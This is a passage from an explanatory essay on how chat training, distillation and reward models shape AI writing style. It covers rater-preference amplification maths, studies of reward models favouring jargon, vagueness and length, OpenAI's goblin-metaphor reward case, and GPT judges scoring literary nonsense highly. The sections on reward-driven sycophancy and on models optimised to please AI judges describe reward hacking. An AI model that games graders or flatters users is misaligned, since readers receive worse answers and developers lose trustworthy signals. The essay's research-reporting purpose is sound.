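Chat training may also change vocabulary. According to Reinhart's annotated reading list, *LLM style*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) compared base and chat versions from several model families and found a shift towards words of Romance origin. They suggest that such words have sounded formal and prestigious in English since the ruling class brought them in. Reinhart wants to see the words before judging the claim.

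Training on example answers can also change a model's style. In an experiment summarised in the same reading list, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained models further on real tweets, which greatly reduced the differences between the models' tweets and human ones. If training on enough suitable texts can weaken a habit, training on other texts can presumably introduce one.

The training examples for most commercial models are secret, but those for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, are public. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data to find out why language models repeat the same words and details in their stories. They asked four small current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, to write a story, 5,000 times each and with no further guidance. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least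 one of the same 11 words. Half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

"Elias" accounted for 2,428 of every million words in these stories. The rate was 2.7 per million in contemporary novels, 4.0 in the fiction used in the first stage of Olmo 3's training, and 52.7 in the stories used in its later training. The rate in the generated stories was therefore 46 times as high as in the later training stories. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data, and 10.9% in the data for the final stage, in which the model generates answers that are scored.

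So a habit can dominate a model's output without being common in any of its training data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the model learned to avoid most of the other stories, many of which involved copyrighted characters or adult content, and used what was left. They did not test this. They also counted only the winning answer in each preference pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether judges favoured lighthouses over the alternatives. As Reinhart notes, the Allen Institute has published Olmo at every stage of training, so generating stories at each stage would show when Elias first appears.

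*Narrative Flattening* (2026) uses such a design. It had a larger Olmo model continue 3,500 stories at four stages: as a base model, after training on example answers, after preference tuning, and after training with verifiable rewards. It reports that the later training narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles. Companies can go further because they hold their own preference data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team with a chatbot in production that checks whether phrases such as "I feel like..." are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. The team then checks whether the model uses them more after each stage, to stop such phrases from accidentally becoming tied to reward. With the same records for "load", "gate" or "boundary" used in a private sense, researchers could answer much of the question about invented terms.

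### How one model's phrases get into another

Many example answers now come from other models. About three quarters of the stories in Olmo 3's later training derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A model trained to predict such answers learns their phrasing along with their facts. If the original model often wrote "genuinely", the new one becomes more likely to write it too, on any subject.

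In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced its accuracy, which means that much of what distinguishes the models is which words they use. The classifier could also tell four base models apart, identifying the right one 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for their chat versions.

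The team then trained two different models on the same set of answers from a third model. The classifier's accuracy at telling their writing apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the team trained one model separately on answers from two different sources, the classifier could tell the two resulting versions apart 98.9% of the time. In these tests, the source of the example answers affected a model's writing style more than the base model did.

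Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best-known suspected case among commercial products. In *Kimi K2*, the blogger thezvi called the K2 model "refreshingly different" and plausibly the best available for creative writing. Ramendik, a technical writer at Red Hat, liked K2's manner enough to try distilling it into smaller IBM models, and says later Kimi models only partly kept it. By August 2026, cmart had named Kimi K3 as a model that sounds like Claude, and Anthropic had reported that Moonshot distilled millions of exchanges with Claude.

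*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a LessWrong post, reports tests run in July 2026 in which Kimi K3 answered "Claude" in four out of ten runs when asked who it was. Three days later it never did, probably because Moonshot had intervened. Its phrasing was less like Claude's than those answers would suggest. The testers gave several models questions that encouraged lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened with a formula such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, Kimi K3 in 11% and GPT-5.2 in none. The word "genuinely" appeared in 92%, 56% and 37% of their answers, respectively. Kimi K3 used em-dashes in 95% of its answers and GPT-5.2 in 92%, while Sonnet used none.

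That result is mixed and narrow. The testers picked the phrases by hand, used one kind of question and compared Kimi with a single Claude model, whereas cmart was judging the voice of blog posts. Neither the testers nor cmart counted invented terms. We should also expect some likeness between models even without copying. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) measured how many words the answers of 25 models had in common and found considerable overlap, with the larger models closest to a consensus.

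Distillation can explain how a style spreads but not where it began, since some model had to acquire it first. It also weakens one argument for user preference, which is that several companies' products share a habit because each company tested it and users liked it. If the products were trained on one another's answers, the habit may have been tested only once or not at all.

### Counting "verbal tics" across companies

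Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) blame preference tuning directly in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. For the paper's April version, they collected 160,000 responses in English and Chinese from eight companies' chat models and searched them for a list of words and phrases. The list included flattering openers ("That's a great question!"), hedges ("It's important to note that"), connecting words such as "Furthermore", stock sympathy ("I understand your concern") and ten overused words such as "delve" and "tapestry". They combined the results into a Verbal Tic Index, on which higher scores mean more formulaic writing.

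Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.590. DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest, at 0.295, and Claude Opus 4.7 second lowest, at 0.317. Listed phrases made up 12.3% of Gemini's output and 5.2% of Claude's. The rates were four to six times higher on subjective tasks than on factual ones, and roughly doubled over a 20-turn conversation.

Claude's good score does not contradict the complaints about its invented terms, because a dictionary of stock phrases would not contain them. The ranking is also hard to check, because the team did not publish the models' responses. By October 2026 the team had rewritten the paper as a review of other people's research and collected no model responses for it.

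They attribute the formulas to preference tuning, which they say rewards them because raters mistake agreeable, polite answers for good ones. They did not test this explanation, which would require a base model or two versions of one model that differ only in preference tuning. The study has neither. The eight companies also differ in data, example answers, raters and instructions, and any of these could produce the ranking.

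The study's reader ratings complicate this account. In the study, 120 people rated the models from 1 to 5. They rated Gemini, which had the most tics, the least natural (2.87) and the most annoying (3.67). Claude scored 4.12 for naturalness and 1.78 for annoyance. If preference tuning did produce the formulas, the judges who rewarded them either had different tastes from these readers or were responding to something else in the same answers.

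## Reward models that favour jargon and vague wording

When a chat model is trained on a reward model's scores instead of directly on raters' choices, it can end up with a style that raters liked only a little, or not at all. The scores may not match the raters' choices, and training on them can turn a slight preference for a style into near-constant use of it.

### From choices to scores

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the standard procedure. The reward model gives each answer a single number, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects these numbers to the judge's choice between two answers:

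> probability of choosing A over B = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The gap equals the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds that the higher-scoring answer is chosen. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Arena, the public voting site, ranks chat models with the same formula.

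The chat model then writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, the chat model could move towards any text that happened to score well, including nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises this quantity:

> average reward − β × KL divergence

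KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model writes, and it is zero if the probabilities have not changed. Developers choose the number β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The problem has an exact solution. For each question:

> new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

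Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rewrites the quantity above as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this solution. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so no other model does better. The paper's method trains a chat model directly on the paired answers, without a separate reward model, but has the same optimum.

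### How a slight preference grows

Suppose raters choose the answer with a certain flourish 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward model should score the answer with the flourish ln 1.5, or about 0.405, higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the flourish by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. If 1% of the starting model's answers had the flourish, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 58:99, so about 37% of the new model's answers have it.

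The table repeats the calculation for other values. Each cell gives the share of answers with the flourish after training, starting from 1%.

| Raters who choose the flourish | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 55% | 1.2% | 7% | 60% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 37% | 99.6% |

Researchers use small values of β. Singhal and colleagues set it to 0.04, while *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 for one training method and started at 0.01 for another. The top row uses the preference for overused words that Juzek and Ward measured in their second experiment. Their raters judged whole abstracts rather than single flourishes, but the arithmetic shows that even a preference that small could make a rare habit ten times as common.

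These figures come from an idealised calculation. It assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and applies it to every question, and that answers with and without the flourish otherwise score the same. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training only approximates. Values of β can't be compared directly across projects, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

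Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that does not require all else to be equal. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning with a reward model.) They study flattery, but the result applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. At the optimum, the feature becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among the starting model's answers that have it than among those that don't.

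If β is large, this amounts to comparing average scores. If β is small, the few highest-scoring answers dominate the average, so a flourish that usually lowers the score can still become more common if it appears in some of the very best answers. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. This training can't make a feature more common if the model never uses it, so it is more likely to encourage the practice of inventing terms than any particular invented term.

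To test the direction of the effect, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They scored the replies with public reward models, and the agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chat model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more replies, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest.

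Training can exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flourish that the starting model uses in half its answers. Training with β, the weight of the KL penalty, set to 1 raises that to 60% of answers. Setting β to 0.1 raises it to 98%, so the other 40% of raters rarely get the answers they prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard methods can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It attributes this to the KL penalty, which controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are, and proposes setting the two separately.

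### Length, where the whole process is visible

Singhal and colleagues traced one preference from the comparison data to the finished models. They tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets of paired answers. In WebGPT, human raters judged the answers. In Stack, which comes from technical question-and-answer sites, the better answer was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer to be good and the other to be bad.

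| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before tuning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after tuning, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain that did not come from length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the team compared answers of similar length from before and after tuning. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement in reward disappeared. Stack's figure may be high partly because its answers were already near the length limit and could not get much longer.

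The WebGPT raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest. The team tracked how the reward models learned and found a likely reason. In most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close, because whatever had decided the rater's choice was hard to learn. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the rater had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy to detect, and raters chose the longer answer slightly more than half the time, so the reward model relied on length far more than they had.

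The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for normal preference tuning. On RLCD, it won 64%, against 63% for normal tuning. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer answers, but the length-only WebGPT answers averaged just 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty stopped the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

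Developers have since tried to remove the bias. Lambert notes that two automatic tests of chat models, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now correct their results for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that some reward models now overcorrect. The team took correct answers to school mathematics questions, averaging 171 words, and had a model pad them to 477 words without making them wrong. They then checked how often five reward models scored each version above an incorrect answer of normal length.

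An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had selected training data to avoid rewarding length, more often scored a shorter wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded. The researchers did not train chat models on these scores, so their results don't show how penalizing length would affect style.

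### Testing jargon and vagueness one at a time

A rater may choose an answer full of technical terms because its writer is better informed, not because of the terms themselves. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers meant to differ in only one of five features: jargon, vagueness, length, list formatting or flattery.

The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any other effect of rewriting would appear in both. One answer with added jargon begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", while the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure. The vague version of another answer says that exercise "supports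 health", while the original says that it reduces a particular kind of fat.

Four reward models scored the pairs. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers also recruited 300 fluent English speakers in the United States and United Kingdom, and three people judged each pair. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs because those questions were about language research.

The majority of readers chose the version with jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. Readers chose the padded version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. The reward models also scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

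These reward models favoured vague wording but were nearly indifferent to jargon, which readers clearly disliked. A chat model tuned on such scores might not use more jargon, but tuning on readers' own choices would have reduced it. The percentages alone aren't enough to predict the effect of training, which depends on how much the scores differ as well as on which version wins.

Majority votes also overstate how much the readers agreed. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three readers agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs. The vagueness result has a different weakness, because the authors knew what they were testing when they judged the answers.

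Readers can look up jargon such as "homeostasis", unlike an invented term such as "lie window". GPT-4o was told to write one version for technical readers and the other for non-experts, so the pairs in this experiment compare specialist vocabulary with a simple explanation. People who reject real technical terms seem unlikely to welcome invented ones, but the experiment didn't test this. Vagueness is closer to the use of undefined terms, since both leave the reader without a definite claim, but the vague answers in the study used ordinary words.

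### Where the reward models' tastes came from

All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset of paired answers, so the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, and when only one was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The training data therefore slightly favoured jargon, while the readers in the experiment strongly rejected it.

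Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was more noticeable in the experiment because nothing else differed. In natural answers, jargon appears alongside other qualities, and the reward model may attribute their value to the jargon. Across all five features, answers with more of the feature tended to score higher with the reward models (an average correlation of +0.36) and were slightly less preferred by people (−0.12).

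*RewardExplainer* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in a reward model based on a different language model, Mistral. It analysed 50 pairs of answers and identified six features that could raise a score without improving the answer, including redundant elaboration and "polished or prestigious language". The latter could include ornate phrasing as well as jargon. An analysis of 50 pairs can show that a reward model contains such a shortcut, but not how much the shortcut would change a chat model's writing.

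To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on these edited pairs, in which only the losing answer had the feature. With 750 edited pairs for jargon, along with some ordinary pairs, the share of test pairs in which the jargon version scored higher fell by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1). With 1,000 edited pairs for vagueness, the share in which the vague version scored higher fell by 29.8 points (16.5 to 43.2).

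Disagreement with people also fell, by 17 points for jargon and 22.7 for vagueness. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, well within the range of chance. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

A correction that takes fairly few resources can therefore bring scores closer to readers' choices. But GPT-4o followed the same instructions to add jargon to the training and test pairs, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise its rewriting. The team also did not tune a chat model with the corrected scores to check whether it wrote more plainly.

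### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe another bias, which comes from the raters themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The researchers call the resulting preference for conventional wording typicality bias. They measure how conventional an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as:

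> reward = true usefulness + α × ln(base model's probability of the answer)

A positive α means that raters reward familiar text for being familiar. To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness score, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's predicted chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was clearly more typical than its rival (one standard deviation above average) than when it was clearly less typical (one standard deviation below).

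If we put this reward into the formula for the optimum, and training starts from the base model, the result is:

> new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was three times as likely as another equally useful answer becomes nine times as likely. Where many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, the model gives the most predictable ones over and over. The derivation shows the direction of the effect, but the measured α can't be put directly into the formula to calculate its size, because the team estimated α from the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

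The evidence for the raters' bias also has limits. Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign clear text a higher probability, so raters may have chosen the more probable answer because it was clearer. The team also checked four other collections and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. The effect was weakest in OpenAI's collection of summaries. *From Lists to Emojis* points out that GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four, UltraFeedback, so part of this evidence reflects a language model's preferences.

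Typicality bias would help to explain why chat models repeat familiar phrases such as "it's important to note that". It is a weaker explanation for a word like "delves", which was much rarer in ordinary text than "explores" or "examines", because a preference for familiar wording should have made it rarer still. But if training on example answers had already made "delves" or "underscores" a likely choice, the same bias could then make it even more likely, provided raters also liked such words.

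*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on example answers can make a model's output more uniform or leave it too varied, depending on the model and the data. The reward model's bias may therefore have a narrower or wider range of outputs to act on during preference tuning.

However, a bias toward familiar text should make preference tuning reduce the use of invented terms. A base model gives "honesty gate" a very low probability because almost nobody has written it, so raters who prefer familiar text should mark it down. If preference tuning does encourage invented terms, raters must have some other preference that outweighs this one. An obvious possibility is that they like answers that sound expert, but the readers who compared jargon with plain wording preferred the plain wording.

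### How far scores can drift from choices

A small part of the training data can strongly affect which answers a reward model favours. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first trained a reward model on about 71,600 pairs of answers, none of which contained lists. It was almost neutral, scoring the answer with a list higher in 51% of pairs with the same content. That figure rose to 77.5% when they added about 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the data, in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Chat models tuned with the biased scores then used the favoured formatting more often. The experiment covered only formatting, but if raters preferred impressive terms in only a few hundred answers, a reward model could learn that preference too.

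Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that original model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in the values they favour from those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data. They studied values, not prose style, but the finding means that identical choices by raters can produce different scores.

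Reward models' scores also vary with which chat model's writing an answer resembles. For each of 4,800 answers and ten chat models, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more likely that chat model was to write the answer than other chat models were, and compared this with the reward. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular combinations of reward model and chat model. A reward model could therefore help spread one chat model's style to another, in addition to any direct copying of answers. The researchers think it plausible that the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have the same effect, but could not check because those companies don't release the probabilities needed for the calculation.

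*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares a model tuned on a reward model's scores with the best model that people could have had at the same distance from the starting point. It proves that, for some combinations of preferences and of pairs shown to raters, the tuned model can fall short by an arbitrarily large factor. That is the worst case, and measured gaps are smaller, such as the one between 47.5% and 20.9% in the jargon experiment. That gap is still enough to separate near-indifference from clear dislike, so a researcher who wants to know whether people liked a style has to look at their choices, not at the scores or at how the finished model writes.

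## Creature metaphors and literary nonsense: when an automatic grader rewards figures of speech

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often, usually in metaphors. An answer might call some small thing a "little goblin". The experiments on jargon and vagueness did not cover ornate phrasing like this. OpenAI looked for the cause in its training records and published its findings.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

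OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The staff were not especially alarmed at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch.

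With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in conversations where users had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

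OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly. The instruction to be playful explained some of the clustering, since it leads a model to use more odd images. But mentions of goblins also seemed to increase from one release to the next, which made the staff suspect the training.

Part of that training was reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

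This doesn't prove that the word itself earned the higher score. An answer that mentioned a goblin probably contained other jokes too, and the reward may have been responding to those. Training makes a word more common if it keeps appearing in high-scoring answers, whether or not it caused the scores. But if the reward favours whimsy in general, removing "goblin" won't fix the problem, because the model can still be whimsical in other ways.

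GPT-5.5, the next model, shows some sign of this. When OpenAI searched its example answers, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The habit therefore extended beyond one word, but reusing a few creature names is much narrower than inventing a new name for whatever the model is explaining.

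OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference in scores or the number of datasets in the audit, so 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210. It also doesn't say what produced the score. If the score came from a reward model trained on people's choices, some raters may have liked the creatures, but if it came from an AI judge working from a description of the personality, perhaps no person had ever expressed a view on them.

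### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting

A third of the goblins appeared in responses from outside the Nerdy setting, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions. To find out whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked mentions during training both with and without those instructions. As the creatures became more common in the Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the others. If the rate tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the instructions, for instance, it might triple from 0.1 to 0.3 without them. (These rates are made up to show the pattern.)

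This spread is unsurprising, because the same network writes all the answers and the Nerdy instructions are only part of its input. When training makes creature metaphors more likely after those instructions, some of the changes to the network also affect what it writes without them. A reward that applies only to Nerdy answers does not correct this.

The habit can also spread when developers take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples in later training, which they often do. If some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the model learns to treat them as a normal part of a good answer. It then mentions goblins more often, so the next set of examples may contain more of them. OpenAI calls this a feedback loop.

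Reuse can make a habit hard to remove. If the starting model has already learned from its examples to write about goblins, a KL penalty helps preserve the habit by keeping the model close to that starting point. Removing the reward would stop the habit from growing but might not reverse it.

GPT-5.5's behavior is consistent with this account. Users could never choose a Nerdy setting for it, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. However, OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. The company reports no experiment that separates the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, and that reusing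 answers can spread or reinforce a tic.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were strictly relevant. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that users found the instruction after the model's release.

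The goblins in Codex also show that ornate phrasing can appear in technical work even when no one rewarded it there. OpenAI had meant to encourage playfulness in a chatbot personality, but creature metaphors appeared in its coding tool.

### Why the training records matter

Someone outside OpenAI might have noticed, by counting, that Nerdy answers contained more goblins. They would probably have attributed this to the Nerdy instructions, which were only partly responsible, or they might have guessed that users had been giving a thumbs-up to answers with goblins in them. Juzek and Ward had the same difficulty finding the cause of "delve", because they could not see the scores that any company had used in training.

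OpenAI could see those scores, so it could compare two answers to the same task, check which one had received the higher reward, and watch the word become more common during training. This makes its account much better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models. It is still not a controlled experiment, which would mean training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. Outsiders also can't check the figures, and OpenAI decided which ones to publish.

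No user is known to have asked for goblins. People who selected the Nerdy setting had asked for a playful style, and some may have enjoyed the results, but everyone else got the creature metaphors without choosing the setting. OpenAI says the goblins are delightful or annoying "depending on who you ask", and it published a command that removes the instruction against them from Codex. It gives no figures on how many people liked them. The case shows how a reward can produce ornate phrasing, but not whether users would have voted for it.

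### GPT-5's fiction and the nonsense tests

Readers can usually tell what a goblin metaphor means, even if it is tiresome, but some readers of GPT-5's fiction found comparisons that made little sense. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes a story in which a courier "winked like delivery guys do when they pretend they know your whole life". As far as the user knows, delivery drivers don't do this. The user calls GPT-5 a great model but says odd word choices and borderline nonsense make its stories unreadable.

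The user blames temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. If it is too high, the model sometimes picks an unlikely word and then has to finish the sentence from there. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, proposed another explanation in August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release. He argued that OpenAI had optimised the model to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent.

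If training selected the strange images because an AI judge scored them highly, similar images should also get good scores from an AI judge. There is no particular reason to expect this if the images are random slips.

Heilig tested this by asking GPT models to rate sentences out of 10 for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report from news agency AFP, describes his later tests. He began with a very plain text, "The man walked down the street. It was raining," followed by a sentence in which the man saw a surveillance camera. Heilig then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon.

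The most extreme versions were almost pure nonsense. In one, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", which might mean "the body of the twilight of the gods bled through a code computed from data". It also mentioned an "eschaton", or end of the world, "pooling in existential void". Together these words don't describe anything, though any of them could appear in a serious book. The GPT models rated the passage highly, and Heilig says they consistently scored nonsense higher.

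He found the effect in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, even when they reasoned before answering, which one might expect to help them notice that the passage makes no sense. The report doesn't give the scores, so it is unclear how large the advantage was or whether it shrank in the newer models.

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments that he asked GPT to evaluate, and the model's response changed, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Literary-sounding words therefore don't seem to raise scores by a fixed amount in every kind of text, so we can't assume that the result for fiction applies to explanations.

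After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had started to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". This suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases, or articles quoting them, may instead have been included in the training text of later models. In either case, researchers need to write new nonsense phrases to test a new model fairly.

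Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that such text can bypass an AI's judgement. But he was not sure people are very different, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. To find out, researchers would have to give the same passages to human readers, preferably including some who rarely read literary fiction and might mistake obscurity for depth.

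### Was GPT-5 trained to please an AI judge?

If Heilig is right about GPT-5, its fiction developed a problem in much the same way as the goblin metaphors did. Good literary prose often contains surprising images, so a grader can come to treat them as a sign of good prose. A model can produce a surprising image more easily than it can make one fit the story. Training favours whatever raises the score, so the model uses more of these images. If developers train the next model on the resulting stories, that model starts out with the habit.

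OpenAI documented that the reward favored the word "goblin" and that the word became more common during training, and it found the word in later example answers. Heilig measured only how the judges scored nonsense. He had no access to OpenAI's training records, so he could not check whether an AI judge had graded GPT-5's stories during training, or what kind of writing that judge scored highly.

His result has another possible explanation. GPT-5 may have learned its strange images from example answers written by people or by another model. It would then be likely to use such images in its own stories, and it might also rate them highly in other texts because they resembled what it had learned to treat as good writing. Its writing and ratings would then match even if no AI judge was used in its training.

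Scores from older models would help decide between these explanations. Any AI judge that graded GPT-5 during its training was probably an earlier model, but the tests that The Star describes begin with GPT-5 itself. Heilig's explanation would look much weaker if the older models gave nonsense low marks. It would be more plausible if they gave it high marks, as GPT-5 did, though we still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had used them as judges.

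Heilig also warns that companies increasingly use AI models to grade one another's output, which could pass such preferences from one version to the next. The effect persisted up to GPT-5.4, which fits that idea, but OpenAI reusing much of the same training data for each release could also explain it. The goblin case makes the warning more credible because a preference in an automatic score did become a habit in OpenAI's models. But that score was for a playful personality, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover how it grades fiction.

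### What AI judges reward in stories

Heilig's passages were deliberately absurd. Other researchers have asked AI judges to rate ordinary stories, and their results give a better idea of what training on such ratings might encourage.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI judge with human raters on 11 aspects of creativity. For authenticity, the human raters gave stories by AI models an average of 3.50 and stories by people 3.27. The AI judge gave them 4.97 and 4.42. On several other aspects, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every AI-written story a perfect score.

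That is a serious failing in a judge, but it would not necessarily push a model towards ornate phrasing. If every story gets full marks, training on those scores won't favour the ones with more metaphors. The judge would have to rate some of the model's stories above others, for example by choosing the better of two, and prefer the more ornate ones. A general bias towards AI-written stories isn't evidence of that preference.

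*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ratings from both AI judges and non-expert readers rose with lexical complexity, such as the number of different words in a story. Experts responded more to how diverse and surprising the stories were. The AI judges and non-experts also tended to rate AI-written stories as more creative than human ones.

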